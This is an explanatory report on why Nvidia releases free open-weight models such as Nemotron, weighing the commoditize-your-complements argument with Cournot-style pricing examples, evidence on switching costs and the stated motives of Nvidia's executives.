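# Nvidia's open AI models as a strategy to commoditize the model layer

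## What does Nvidia sell, and what does it give away?

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It also builds AI models and lets anyone download them for free. Its sales, nearly all of them data center hardware, came to $115.8 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, while the downloads brought in nothing. People disagree about why the company does both.

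### Models, weights and tokens

An AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the developer repeatedly runs the function on enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights to improve the output. The final weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model, or train it further on their own data to change how it behaves.

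Inference is running a trained model to produce output. A developer pays for training before the model earns anything, whereas inference costs money every time somebody uses the model. Both are usually measured in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Nvidia trained one of its recent models, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, on about 26 trillion tokens.

Use of the model is also priced by the token. On October 17, 2026, ModelIndex.ai's *Nemotron 3.5 Super VL API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price tracker, listed five companies that would run this model for paying customers. The cheapest charged $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million tokens written, and the most expensive charged $0.25 and $1.25. At the lowest rates, a job that reads ten million tokens and writes two million costs $1.80. All five companies can download the weights for free, so the customer's payment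 covers hardware, electricity, staff and the host's profit.

Outsiders use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, by sending requests to the developer's service or to a licensed host, without ever holding the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. "Open source" is a stricter term. In *Open Language Models*, a 2026 guest lecture at Harvard, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for models that also come with their training data and code, so that others can replicate and study them. Few models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

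### The layers of the AI business

It helps to picture the industry as a stack in which each layer buys from the one below.

Chips are the bottom layer. Nvidia is the largest seller, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures its designs. Some large buyers also design their own chips, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Companies in this layer earn money by selling hardware or save money by not having to buy it.

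Cloud companies come next. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, along with younger specialists such as CoreWeave and Nebius, fill data centers with chips and rent out the computing power. Their profit is the rent minus the cost of the equipment, buildings and electricity.

Above them is the model layer, the companies that develop and sell models. Developers of closed models charge subscriptions or a price per token. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). The developer of an open-weight model earns nothing from a download, but other companies can earn money by hosting the model and charging for inference. One host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day that summer.

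Applications such as coding assistants, customer service systems and office software are the top layer. Their makers charge customers and either pay for models out of that revenue or run an open-weight model themselves. Salesforce, SAP and Shopify are among the companies that build on Nvidia's free models, according to *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026).

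Money flows down the stack. A business pays for an application, the application's maker pays for tokens, the seller of the tokens pays a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company buys chips. Some companies work in more than one layer. Google works in all four, and Nvidia, by developing models, works in at least two.

### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip first built for video games. GPUs suit AI because training and inference consist mostly of simple calculations, and a GPU can do thousands of them at once. A large model needs many GPUs working together, so Nvidia also sells the networking equipment that connects them, ordinary processors to run alongside them, and subscriptions to software for operating AI systems.

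Nvidia increasingly sells all its hardware as one machine. Its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack that links 72 GPUs. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, argues that cloud companies buying such systems now have to consider the connections between chips, the memory, the power supply and the cooling as well as the speed of each chip, because an expensive installation pays for itself only if all of it stays busy.

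The business is very profitable. Nvidia reported that revenue for the quarter was 103% higher than a year earlier and that its gross margin was 74.8%, meaning that about $25 of every $100 customers paid went on making and delivering the products. Research, salaries and other operating expenses took another $9.2 billion, leaving an operating profit of $77.5 billion. Nvidia's sales in that one quarter were well above the annual pace SemiAnalysis gave for Anthropic. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter and a somewhat lower gross margin, between 71% and 72%.

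Data center products made up $107.6 billion of the total, or 93%. A summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), gives the split by type of customer:

| Customers or products | Revenue in the quarter |
|---|---|
| Hyperscale (the largest cloud and internet companies) | $60.1 billion |
| AI clouds, industrial and enterprise customers | $47.5 billion |
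| Edge computing (devices outside data centers) | $8.2 billion |

Nvidia's accounts have no revenue line for models. Nvidia also doesn't report revenue from training and inference separately, as Blackwood points out, so it is hard to tell from the accounts how much of the hardware is used to run models and how much to create them.

Any change Nvidia causes in the price of models affects some of its most important users, because the developers of closed models use its products too. In the same quarter, Nvidia expanded Anthropic's access to its systems through cloud providers and named OpenAI among the companies building with its new processors (TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026)).

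### What Nvidia gives away

Nvidia's best-known free models are the Nemotron family, which work mainly with language. Nvidia designs them for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program. Nvidia's *LLM Info*, a reference page on the family, lists Nemotron 3 Nano at about 30 billion weights, Super at about 120 billion and Ultra at about 550 billion. Each model uses only about a tenth of its weights for any one token, which keeps the cost of inference down. A small component inside the model selects which parts to switch on.

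A model's size limits who can run it. Even when heavily compressed to four bits per weight, Ultra takes up roughly 280 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary personal computer can hold in memory. Nvidia has also made models for smaller machines. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt has 74 billion weights at two bits each and fits within 24 gigabytes, so it can run on a good graphics card in a PC (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*).

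Nvidia publishes much of what went into the models along with the weights. By August 2026 this included more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, about 50 million examples for the later stages of training, and 55 "environments", which are automatically scored practice tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. The company also publishes its recipes, the step-by-step settings for training and testing. A competitor could use this material to build its own model, independent of Nvidia. Most developers of open-weight models release far less, but Nemotron is not fully open source either. According to Lambert, Nvidia releases a good amount of the data, but not all of it.

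Language is only part of the range. Nvidia's other open models include:

- Cosmos, which simulates physical surroundings for training robots and vehicles, and GR00T 2, which robots use to learn skills from human demonstrations;
- Alpamayo 2 Edge, which interprets a road scene and plans a vehicle's movements;
- the BioNeMo models for biology, among them a protein design model that Nvidia made with the Baker Lab at the University of Washington;
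- Kumo, which makes predictions from business records, and Ising, which helps to calibrate quantum computers and correct their errors.

These specialized models make it harder to find one explanation for everything Nvidia gives away. A company that makes robots or drugs could hardly replace GR00T or BioNeMo with a chatbot subscription, so releasing these models puts much less pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic than releasing a language model does.

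Nvidia released its first Nemotron model in 2023. The current generation began with Nemotron 3 Nano in December 2025, followed by Super in March 2026 and Ultra in June. The first Nemotron 3.5 models, small ones for speech and content filtering, also came out in June. The more capable Super VL, which handles images as well as text, followed in October, along with Bolt. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super for early 2027. Nobody can download it yet, although some coverage, including the headline of Martindale's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (2026), made it sound like a finished release. Nvidia promises that it will run five times as fast as comparable models. According to Hintze's *KI-Agenten auf Speed*, a smaller model from the same announcement, Nemotron 3.5 Decision, is due in mid-December.

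Nvidia is also buying the place where most of this sharing happens. In September 2026 it agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a website where developers have posted more than 3 million models, their own and other people's (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Jensen Huang, the Nvidia co-founder who signed the announcement, was the leading public advocate of its open models. He resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, after what the board described as a breach of the company's code of conduct. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is running the company for now and has told investors that its ambition will not change (Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

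### How good the free models are

The most capable models are closed, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the leading open-weight model on December 3, 2026, on an index compiled by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, was 177 days behind.

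Nemotron does not seem to belong in the leading group. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models from February 2023 to August 2026 includes no Nemotron model, and its four entries for 2026 are all Chinese. A lecturer's selection is weak evidence of rank, but it is consistent with how Nvidia presents the family. The company describes its case for Nemotron as economic, not as a claim to top a leaderboard. It reasons that most steps in an agent's work are routine, so a fast, cheap model can handle most of them and a stronger model can do the planning. Based on its own tests, Nvidia claims that Nemotron 3 Ultra has five times the output speed of open models in the same class.

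That is an unusual thing for a model developer to compete on, but a natural one for a company that sells hardware. Many observers explain the free models with the commoditization argument, which holds that Nvidia releases them to keep models cheap, so that more of the money spent on AI goes to hardware. Commoditizing a product means making it so interchangeable that competition drives its price down towards the cost of supplying it. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that open models will do this to the model layer, with disastrous results for the leading developers' profit margins. One question is whether the argument is right about Nvidia's motives and about where the money ends up. The other is what the free models mean for safety, because nobody can take back weights that anyone can download.

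## Why would a hardware seller want models to be cheap?

Chips and AI models are complements, which means that people use them together and a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Joel Spolsky, a former product manager at Microsoft, gave the example of flights to Miami and hotel rooms there. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his blog Joel on Software, he tried to explain why large public companies were paying teams of programmers to write software that anyone could get for free.

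Spolsky wrote, "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." He reasoned that if a company sells more whenever a complement gets cheaper, it should want its complements to be as cheap as possible. It should therefore encourage competition between interchangeable products in the complement's market, while keeping its own product out of such competition.

### IBM, Microsoft and the layer next door

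When IBM designed its personal computer, it used off-the-shelf parts and published a manual describing how they connected. Other companies could then make compatible memory cards, hard drives and graphics cards. Competition made these add-ins cheap, which increased demand for the PC.

Microsoft then did the same thing to IBM. It supplied the PC's operating system but took care not to sell IBM an exclusive license. That let it sell the same system to Compaq and hundreds of other companies that had used IBM's own manual to help copy the PC. PC makers ended up with interchangeable products and thin margins, and nearly every machine they sold needed an operating system from Microsoft. Both companies had encouraged competition in a neighboring layer, but Microsoft gained more because its own layer was hard to copy.

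The writer Gwern, whose essay *Laws of Tech* collects dozens of such cases, treats the strategy as an alternative to owning every layer. A finished product depends on many layers, and the companies in them have no fixed way of dividing what the customer pays. One company can resolve this by buying or building the other layers, but that takes a great deal of capital, may run into antitrust law and means competing with specialists at every level. It can often get much the same result by dominating one layer and encouraging enough competition in the next to keep prices there low. Releasing some intellectual property may be enough to create that competition.

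Gwern also describes the strategy as defensive, because it keeps companies in the commoditized layer too small and too poor to become a threat. By this reasoning, a chipmaker would prefer many model developers to one even if the price of models stayed the same, because a single dominant developer could bargain hard over chips or design its own.

Gwern lists Nvidia among the companies that release models and datasets because they make their money elsewhere, in its case from hardware. Companies that rent out chips have the same incentive. CoreWeave, for instance, was an early funder of EleutherAI, a group that set out to build an open replica of OpenAI's GPT-3. The strategy fails when a company has no second product that customers want. Stability AI commoditized its own product by funding and releasing the Stable Diffusion image models, but few customers wanted its hosting or customization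 services, and the gains went to other companies, including cheap cloud hosts.

### Copper, zinc and brass

Neither essay says how much a company gains from a cheaper complement. The French mathematician Augustin Cournot worked out the underlying pricing problem in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838). He imagined that copper and zinc were useful only for making brass, that one company owned all the copper and another all the zinc, and that neither metal cost anything to produce. Each company set the price that earned it the most, taking the other's price as given. Cournot proved that brass would then cost more than if a single company owned both metals.

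When the copper owner raises its price, people buy less brass, so the zinc owner loses sales too. The copper owner ignores that loss because it falls on someone else. The zinc owner does the same, so both charge more than would maximize their combined profit. Economists call this double marginalization because the customer pays two monopoly margins.

*Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot* (Salinger, 2008) illustrates this with peanut butter and jelly. Each product has a single seller, each jar costs $2 to make and sells for $4, and each company sells two million jars a year for a profit of $4 million. If only the jelly company cuts its price, to $3.20, sales of each product rise to 2.6 million jars, but the jelly company's profit falls to $3.12 million. If both companies cut their prices to $3.60, sales rise by the same amount and each company earns $4.16 million, so both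 would prefer the lower prices, but neither will cut first.

Cournot also showed that, among competitive producers, when one component becomes more expensive to make, the price of the other falls because people buy less of the combination. Spolsky's principle describes the reverse case, in which one component gets cheaper and the seller of the other can charge more.

### A worked example

Now put chips in the place of copper and models in the place of zinc. One chipmaker and one lab with a closed model serve every user, and each unit of AI use needs one unit from each of them. Call the chip price h, the model price m and the amount of use Q:

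Q = 100 − (h + m)

People would use 100 units of AI if it were free, and one unit fewer for each increase of 1 in the total price. There are no other costs, so a company's profit is its price multiplied by Q, the number of units used.

If the chipmaker charges h per unit and the lab charges m, the chipmaker earns h × (100 − m − h). The two factors add up to 100 − m, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the chipmaker's best price is (100 − m) / 2. Likewise, the lab's best price is (100 − h) / 2. If the lab starts at 50, the chipmaker charges 25, the lab moves to 37.5, the chipmaker moves to 31.25, and so on until both settle at 33.3. Users then pay a total of 66.7 per unit and use 33.3 units, and each company earns 1,111.

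Then a free model of equal quality comes out. Nobody will pay the lab for its model any more, so m falls to zero and the most profitable chip price rises to 50. Users pay 50% more for the chips but less in total, 50 instead of 66.7. Use rises to 50 and chip profit to 2,500.

In this example, the chipmaker gains 1,389, which is the most it would be willing to spend on making the free model. About four fifths of the gain, 1,111, is profit that moves from the lab to the chipmaker. Only the other 278 comes from removing the double margin and selling to a larger market.

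The chipmaker could also reach 2,500 by buying the lab. But the lab's owners would want at least the 1,111 they now earn, which would leave the chipmaker at most 278 better off. Releasing a free model is better if it costs less than 1,111 to make. This gives some support to Gwern's idea that commoditizing a layer can be cheaper than owning it.

The table shows how the result changes when the free model is worse than the closed one, or when the chipmaker has rivals.

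| Case | Chip price | Model price | Use | Chip profit | Lab profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free model | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| Free model of equal quality | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Free model, quality gap of 10 | 45 | 10 | 45 | 2,025 | 450 |
| Free model, quality gap of 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Chip price capped at 20, no free model | 20 | 40 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 |
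| Chip price capped at 20, free model | 20 | 0 | 80 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Same, but half the use moves to rival chips | 20 | 0 | 80 | 800 | 0 |

#### When the free model is worse

The quality gap is how much more users would pay for the best closed model than for the best open one. If the gap is 10, the lab can charge up to 10, because above that users would be better off with the free model. The chipmaker then charges 45 and earns 2,025, keeping about two thirds of the gain. If the gap is 20, it keeps about one third. Above a gap of 33.3, the free model has no effect, because the lab would charge only 33.3 without it.

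This works even if nobody uses the free model. The lab can keep every customer by charging slightly less than the gap, and chip profit still rises by about 900. The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about actual open releases, which limit what closed providers can charge for a given quality even if nobody switches. Low usage of Nemotron would therefore be poor evidence against the commoditization argument.

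A better test is whether Nemotron is the best free model a customer can use, because only the best one sets the limit. If a free model with a gap of 10 is already available, releasing another with a gap of 20 adds nothing to chip profit. For many customers, Moonshot and its Chinese competitors are probably holding prices down already, at no cost to Nvidia. But some customers can't use Chinese models. Australia, for example, banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025 (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). For customers with such rules or similar worries, a weaker model from Nvidia could still set the limit.

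#### When the chipmaker has rivals

Suppose rival chips, including those that large buyers design for themselves, stop the chipmaker from charging more than 20. Without a free model, the lab charges 40 because chips are cheap, and the chipmaker earns only 800. A free model doubles both use and chip profit, but most of the benefit goes to users. Their total price drops from 60 to 20, and the chipmaker can't raise its own price to recover any of that.

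The hardware seller gains from a free model only if the extra use runs on its own chips. If half of all use moves to rival chips, its profit falls back to 800 and it loses the money it spent on the model. Spolsky thought Sun Microsystems made this kind of mistake. Sun sold hardware and paid for free software, as the strategy recommends, but it also promoted Java, a programming language meant to run on any machine. That made all hardware, including Sun's, more interchangeable. A free model that ran equally well on every chip could make Nvidia's chips more interchangeable too.

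#### When other layers have pricing power

The example assumes cloud companies earn nothing. Cournot's formula works for any number of monopolists that each sell one component, so a cloud company can be added. With a chipmaker, a cloud company and a lab, each charges 25, use is 25 and each earns 625. Once the model is free, the remaining two each charge 33.3 and earn 1,111. The chipmaker gains 486, compared with 1,389 in the example without a cloud company. The cloud company also gains 486, though it paid nothing toward the model.

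#### When chips are scarce

If the chipmaker can supply only 33.3 units, a free model can't increase use. The chipmaker can still raise its price to 66.7, which doubles its profit to 2,222. Users pay the same total as before, but the chipmaker now receives the part the lab used to charge. Cheap models can therefore increase a chip seller's profit even during a shortage, but users don't benefit.

### What the example leaves out

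The example's largest omission is training. It assumes people buy chips only to run models, but labs also buy or rent enormous numbers of them to create models, partly with the profits from closed models. Suppose the lab spends its whole profit of 1,111 on chips for training. Since chips cost nothing to make here, the chipmaker earns 2,222 before a free model wipes out the lab's revenue and 2,500 after, so its gain shrinks from 1,389 to 278. A lab can also spend investors' money on top of its profits. If this one spent more than 1,389 on training chips, the free model would leave the chipmaker worse off.

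Developers of free models also buy training chips, but they have less revenue from models to pay for them. Gwern raises a general version of this problem. If the other layers earn almost nothing, it isn't clear who will develop the technology that the dominant company needs from them. For instance, Apple has had to lend money to suppliers to get new materials and manufacturing methods. Nvidia may face a similar problem, because it wants models to be cheap but also wants developers to be able to afford the next training run.

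The calculation also leaves out time. A free model holds the price down only until the labs release something much better. The 1,389 is therefore the spending limit for the period in which one model stays competitive, and the chipmaker must keep paying for new models to maintain the benefit.

The example also assumes that a unit of use needs the same amount of hardware each time. A model can become cheap because its developer stops charging a margin or because it needs fewer chips, and a chip seller has much less reason to welcome the second. Investors seem to have had this in mind after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell 17% between January 24 and 27. R1 had open weights, but Taboga attributes the fall mainly to reports of how little the model had cost to train and run, which made forecasts of chip demand look too high. He doesn't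 claim to have isolated the effect, since companies were also reporting earnings at the time.

### Can a chipmaker commoditize software?

Spolsky himself gave a reason to doubt that the strategy would work for a company like Nvidia. He thought software can easily commoditize hardware, because a small piece of code can hide the differences between machines, but he found it "incredibly hard" for hardware to commoditize software. When he moved hard drives from IBM computers to Dells, everything ran as before. But he couldn't get used to the free Mozilla browser, though it had all the features he wanted, because a keyboard shortcut was different. StarOffice was also free, but switching to it from Microsoft Office took time and effort.

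In one of his examples, he asked why the companies that made video chips, including Nvidia, didn't commoditize games. He answered that a popular game has no real substitute. Someone who wants to play Halo won't be satisfied with a different game just because it costs less.

But at least one hardware company has succeeded in commoditizing software. In the 1980s the computer maker DEC worried that its rival Sun would set the standard for workstation graphics with a proprietary system. DEC funded a free alternative, the X Window System, and allied with many smaller companies to make it the standard. This took away Sun's advantage in graphics software and moved competition back to hardware, where DEC was strong. Gwern takes the episode from the programmer Eric Raymond's book on open source, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. It suggests that hardware companies can commoditize software that works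 in the background, but not necessarily software that people choose for its own sake, like Halo.

#### How hard is it to switch models?

How easily a language model can be replaced depends on how it is used. A programmer who uses a model through a standard interface can switch to another fairly easily. OpenRouter, for example, is a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), which models a company that supplies AI to its own competitors, notes that such routing software may lower switching costs over time. Those costs stay high when a product depends on one model's particular features or on customized training.

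*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey of 170 active users of chat assistants, in which 82% used at least two and 53% used at least three. But opening a second chat window takes no effort, so these results don't show whether a bank could move its customer service system to a new model.

Usage data from early 2025 showed more loyalty. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked daily use on OpenRouter from January to April. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped but use of competing models didn't visibly change, so customers were moving from one Claude model to another. Sonnet 3.7 also kept its popularity although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper and scored higher on a coding benchmark. Fradkin couldn't tell whether Claude was better in ways that benchmarks miss, or whether brand and integration with coding tools kept customers from switching.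 Both let the lab charge more, so for a chipmaker both are part of the quality gap.

*State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, reached a similar conclusion. Demand responded only weakly to price overall, and many users would pay extra for quality or reliability, so models were "not yet a commodity". But hobbyists and automated pipelines moved readily to cheap models, and some very cheap models led people to use AI for many more tasks.

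Taboga cites an estimate that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, although they cost around six times as much as open ones. By his own figures, the closed models of the four leading American labs still had 62% of the traffic in a week of January 2026, but only 23% by July. Their use almost tripled in those six months, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, but use of all other models grew far faster. OpenRouter attracts the customers who find it easiest to switch, so the share probably fell less in the wider market. Still, customers who can switch evidently do so once the alternatives are good enough. One startup, Lindy, reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

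#### What holds customers in place

Weights are only one part of what most customers buy. A coding assistant such as Claude Code comes with software that selects what to send to the model, runs its commands and recovers from errors. The provider supplies the computing power, promises reliability and accepts legal responsibility. None of that comes with downloaded weights, so Taboga considers an open release only a partial substitute for the closed product. Customers also build up things that are hard to move, such as conversation histories, access permissions, and libraries of prompts and tests written for one model's behavior.

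The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools and data, makes it easier to switch models. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* points out that stored memory makes switching harder, so switching costs can rise even as the price per token falls.

Some of the difficulty of switching is purely technical. In a long conversation, the model needs all the earlier text to produce each new reply, so the host keeps a cache of the calculations it has already done. A new host has no cache and must redo them. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, using a small open-weight model on a laptop graphics chip. With about 65,000 tokens of earlier text, a request without the cache took 48 seconds instead of 0.2 and cost 237 times as much, though still less than a tenth of a cent. The calculations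 have to be redone only once per conversation, and a company can avoid this by sending new conversations to the new model while the old ones finish where they are. Losing the cache can discourage someone from switching halfway through a long task, but it's unlikely to stop a business from changing suppliers.

In the worked example, if the closed model is worth 10 more to users and switching to the free one costs them another 5 per unit of use, the lab can charge 15. Chip profit is then 1,806, and only half of the original gain is left. Spolsky's objection therefore weakens the case for the strategy but doesn't rule it out. The objection is strongest for finished products such as coding agents and office assistants, and weakest for developers who buy tokens in bulk and care mainly about price. Large-scale automated use is also a big market for chips, so the objection is less damaging to Nvidia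 than it would have been to a maker of video chips in 2002.

### What formal models of openness add

Several economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of why a company would open an AI model. They study model developers, not chip sellers, but parts of their reasoning apply to both.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains where some switching costs come from. In the paper's theory, a developer sets a license fee for its AI model and chooses how open to be, meaning how much information and how many tools and rights to share. Another company adapts the model for its own users, and a competing developer enters the market in the next period. The adapting company learns the original model's strengths and failures by working with it, and in the main version of the theory that experience is useless with any other model. Openness makes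 adaptation cheaper, but it also makes the competitor's model easier to adopt.

The developer's best choice depends on how much the customer learns:

- If learning is weak, the developer opens up completely, charges a high fee while it can and lets the customer leave.
- If learning is stronger, it keeps the high fee but shares less, so that leaving is harder.
- If learning is very strong, it lowers the fee and opens up again, though not completely. The low fee gets the customer to use the model heavily, and the experience gained that way keeps the customer from switching.

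The last case matters for the commoditization argument because a developer may set a low price for a closed model to keep its customers. A free model that arrives late then has to compete with what those customers have already learned about the closed one. Xu and colleagues also find that forcing a developer to be fully open can backfire. A developer that can no longer hold on to its customers has no reason to keep its fee low, and the harm from a higher fee may outweigh the benefit of openness. This problem can disappear when customers can transfer their experience to another model.

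*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) adds a motive unrelated to hardware. In its model, only the owner can improve a closed AI model, while every software company that uses an open one helps improve it. Nvidia could benefit similarly if outsiders fix and extend Nemotron. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) gives a non-mathematical account of openness as a competitive strategy, also with model developers as the main actors.

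Mathematical analyses that include hardware usually treat it as a cost. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) analyzes a model provider that sells to two competing companies. As computing gets cheaper, the provider's profits rise and consumers benefit, but the two companies may lose. The principle of complements therefore applies to labs too. They have the same reason to want cheap chips as Nvidia has to want cheap models, and they can act on it by supporting rival chips.

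Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, come closest to describing what is different about a chip seller, although none appears in their model. A developer chooses an openness level ω between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open). Before costs, it receives

(εω + δ(1 − ω)) × revenue

where δ is the share of revenue it can negotiate for a closed model and ε is what it gets from a fully open one. Since nobody pays for the open model, ε consists of indirect benefits such as reputation. Qiu and colleagues find that, without regulation, developers generally prefer to keep a model closed as its initial performance improves, even if reputation is worth a lot to them. A strong model can simply earn too much from subscriptions and licenses.

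A chip seller would also earn income from an open model by selling hardware to the people who use it, and ε doesn't include that income. If those sales are large enough, the seller might open a model that a lab with the same technology would keep closed. Their size depends on chip prices, rival chips and labs' spending on training, so a proper theory of Nvidia's choice would have to include all three.

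*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) discusses Nvidia directly, but without a formal model. It argues that as weights become free and inference gets cheaper, hardware companies capture the value that software companies can't keep. Its main evidence is that Nvidia prefers selling to everyone over backing one model company, which supposedly shows that no model company has a lasting advantage. That doesn't follow, because a company that profits from every buyer would sell to all of them even if one lab were far ahead.

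## Does Nvidia's own account fit the commoditization argument?

Nvidia's leaders say openly that free models are good for its business, but they describe the benefit as growth in the use of AI. They don't talk about taking profit from the closed-model labs, which are also Nvidia's customers.

### What Nvidia's leaders say

Jensen Huang gave his view in a July 2026 interview for Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the frontier at a much lower price. Shares in Nvidia and other chip companies had fallen because investors feared that cheap, efficient models would need less hardware. Huang thought investors had made the same mistake after DeepSeek's release in 2025. "Free AI should be great for hardware," he said. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (2026) reports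 another part of his answer, that good AI from any country, even if it is open, leads to more use, and more use means Nvidia sells more computers.

Huang didn't expect open models to replace closed ones. He told Axios that open models introduce more people to AI, and that many users will still pay for closed services because those services are more convenient, reliable and capable. At a panel discussion in March, he had refused to treat the two as alternatives. "It's proprietary and open," he said, according to PC Gamer. He expected even the developers of closed models to use open ones for parts of an agent's work, while keeping their own model as the "crown jewel".

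Bryan Catanzaro, one of three vice presidents who lead the Nemotron project, told Nathan Lambert in January 2026 that Nvidia has two main reasons for building the models (Interconnects, *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*). The first is to learn what its future hardware systems should do, which he considers essential to the company's survival. The second is to support outside developers, because Nvidia has a chance to sell more whenever AI grows. He added that those sales aren't automatic, and that the project is a business decision, not charity.

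Jonathan Cohen, another Nvidia vice president, joined Catanzaro on the company's podcast for the episode *What Open Source Teaches Us About Making AI Better* (2025). He described models as part of the same platform as chips, networks and software, and said that Nvidia's engineers design them all together. Both men also stressed the control that open models give a company with sensitive data, which can run them on its own machines and adapt them to its own work. Kari Briski, the vice president for generative AI, extended this argument to governments in August 2026, when she wrote that every company and every country needs open frontier models it can rely on from one generation to the next.

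### Four possible motives

Nvidia's leaders directly mention two motives, enlarging total demand for AI and learning what future chips need. Their emphasis on control suggests a third, which is to spread Nvidia's sales beyond a few large buyers by getting more companies and governments to run their own models. The commoditization argument adds a motive they don't mention, keeping models cheap so that more of the money goes to hardware.

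All four could be true at once. But each would lead Nvidia to behave somewhat differently if it were the main one:

| Main motive | How good would the models be? | Would Nvidia publish training data? | Would it praise rivals' open models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping models cheap | As close as possible to the best closed models, unless another free model already does the job | Probably, to help new competitors | Yes |
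| Enlarging total demand | Good enough to make new uses possible | Yes | Yes, and closed models too |
| Spreading sales | Good enough to replace a closed service, in sizes customers can run themselves | Yes, so that customers can adapt the models | Yes, if they run on Nvidia chips |
| Learning what future chips need | Large and technically up to date | No need | No need |

### Learning what future chips need

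A chip designer has to decide in advance which calculations to speed up, and the right choice depends on how developers will build their models. For instance, they may store each number in fewer bits, or divide a model into parts and use only some of them at a time, which changes how much data must travel between chips. Catanzaro said that Nvidia can't simply ask its customers about this, because they spend a great deal to find out what works and keep the results secret. Nvidia can also guess wrong. Its chips have been able to skip zeros in a model's calculations since the Ampere generation, but Catanzaro doesn't think developers use this feature enough.

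Four-bit training is a good example of what the company learns. Most developers train with more precise numbers and compress the model afterwards. Nvidia's team trained in four bits from the start because it knew that its next generation of chips, Blackwell, would be fast at four-bit arithmetic (ByteByteGo's *How NVIDIA Builds Open Models for the Age of AI*). A four-bit number can have only 16 values, so the system groups the numbers in blocks and attaches scaling factors to each block. Customers had little reason to trust this feature of the chips until somebody had used it to train a good model.

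This explains well why Nvidia trains models, but not why it gives them away. Google also designs chips and models together, and it keeps its leading Gemini models closed. Catanzaro says Nvidia releases its models because a team can easily fool itself about a model that nobody else uses. Cohen's reason is that customers can get a faster chip by buying it, but they can benefit from a better training method only if Nvidia teaches it to them. He applies the same reasoning to data, because Nvidia found that a better selection of text made training up to four times as fast.

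Cohen's argument is about how customers can get more out of Nvidia's hardware, so it is a case for increasing demand. Nvidia said one of its 2025 models, Nemotron Nano 2, ran six to twenty times as fast as similarly capable models on the same hardware. A customer who switched to it and did the same amount of work would need at most a sixth as many chips. Nvidia therefore sells more chips only if use grows faster than efficiency, or if the lower running cost wins customers who would otherwise have bought other chips.

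### What is the $26 billion?

In March 2026, WIRED reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* repeated the figure and said executives had confirmed the plans to WIRED. But AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* described the $26 billion as a commitment to rent computing power from cloud companies.

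The filing's wording supports the second description. In November 2025 Nvidia reported $26.0 billion of multi-year cloud service agreements, up from $12.6 billion a quarter earlier, "to support our research and development efforts and DGX™ Cloud offerings". That sentence doesn't mention open models, and DGX Cloud is a service that gives Nvidia's customers access to computing power.

The amount and approximate period match, so WIRED's figure probably came from this. Executives may have told WIRED that much of the rented capacity was for open models. But in the remarks The Decoder quotes, Catanzaro and Briski discuss the models' purpose and give no amount.

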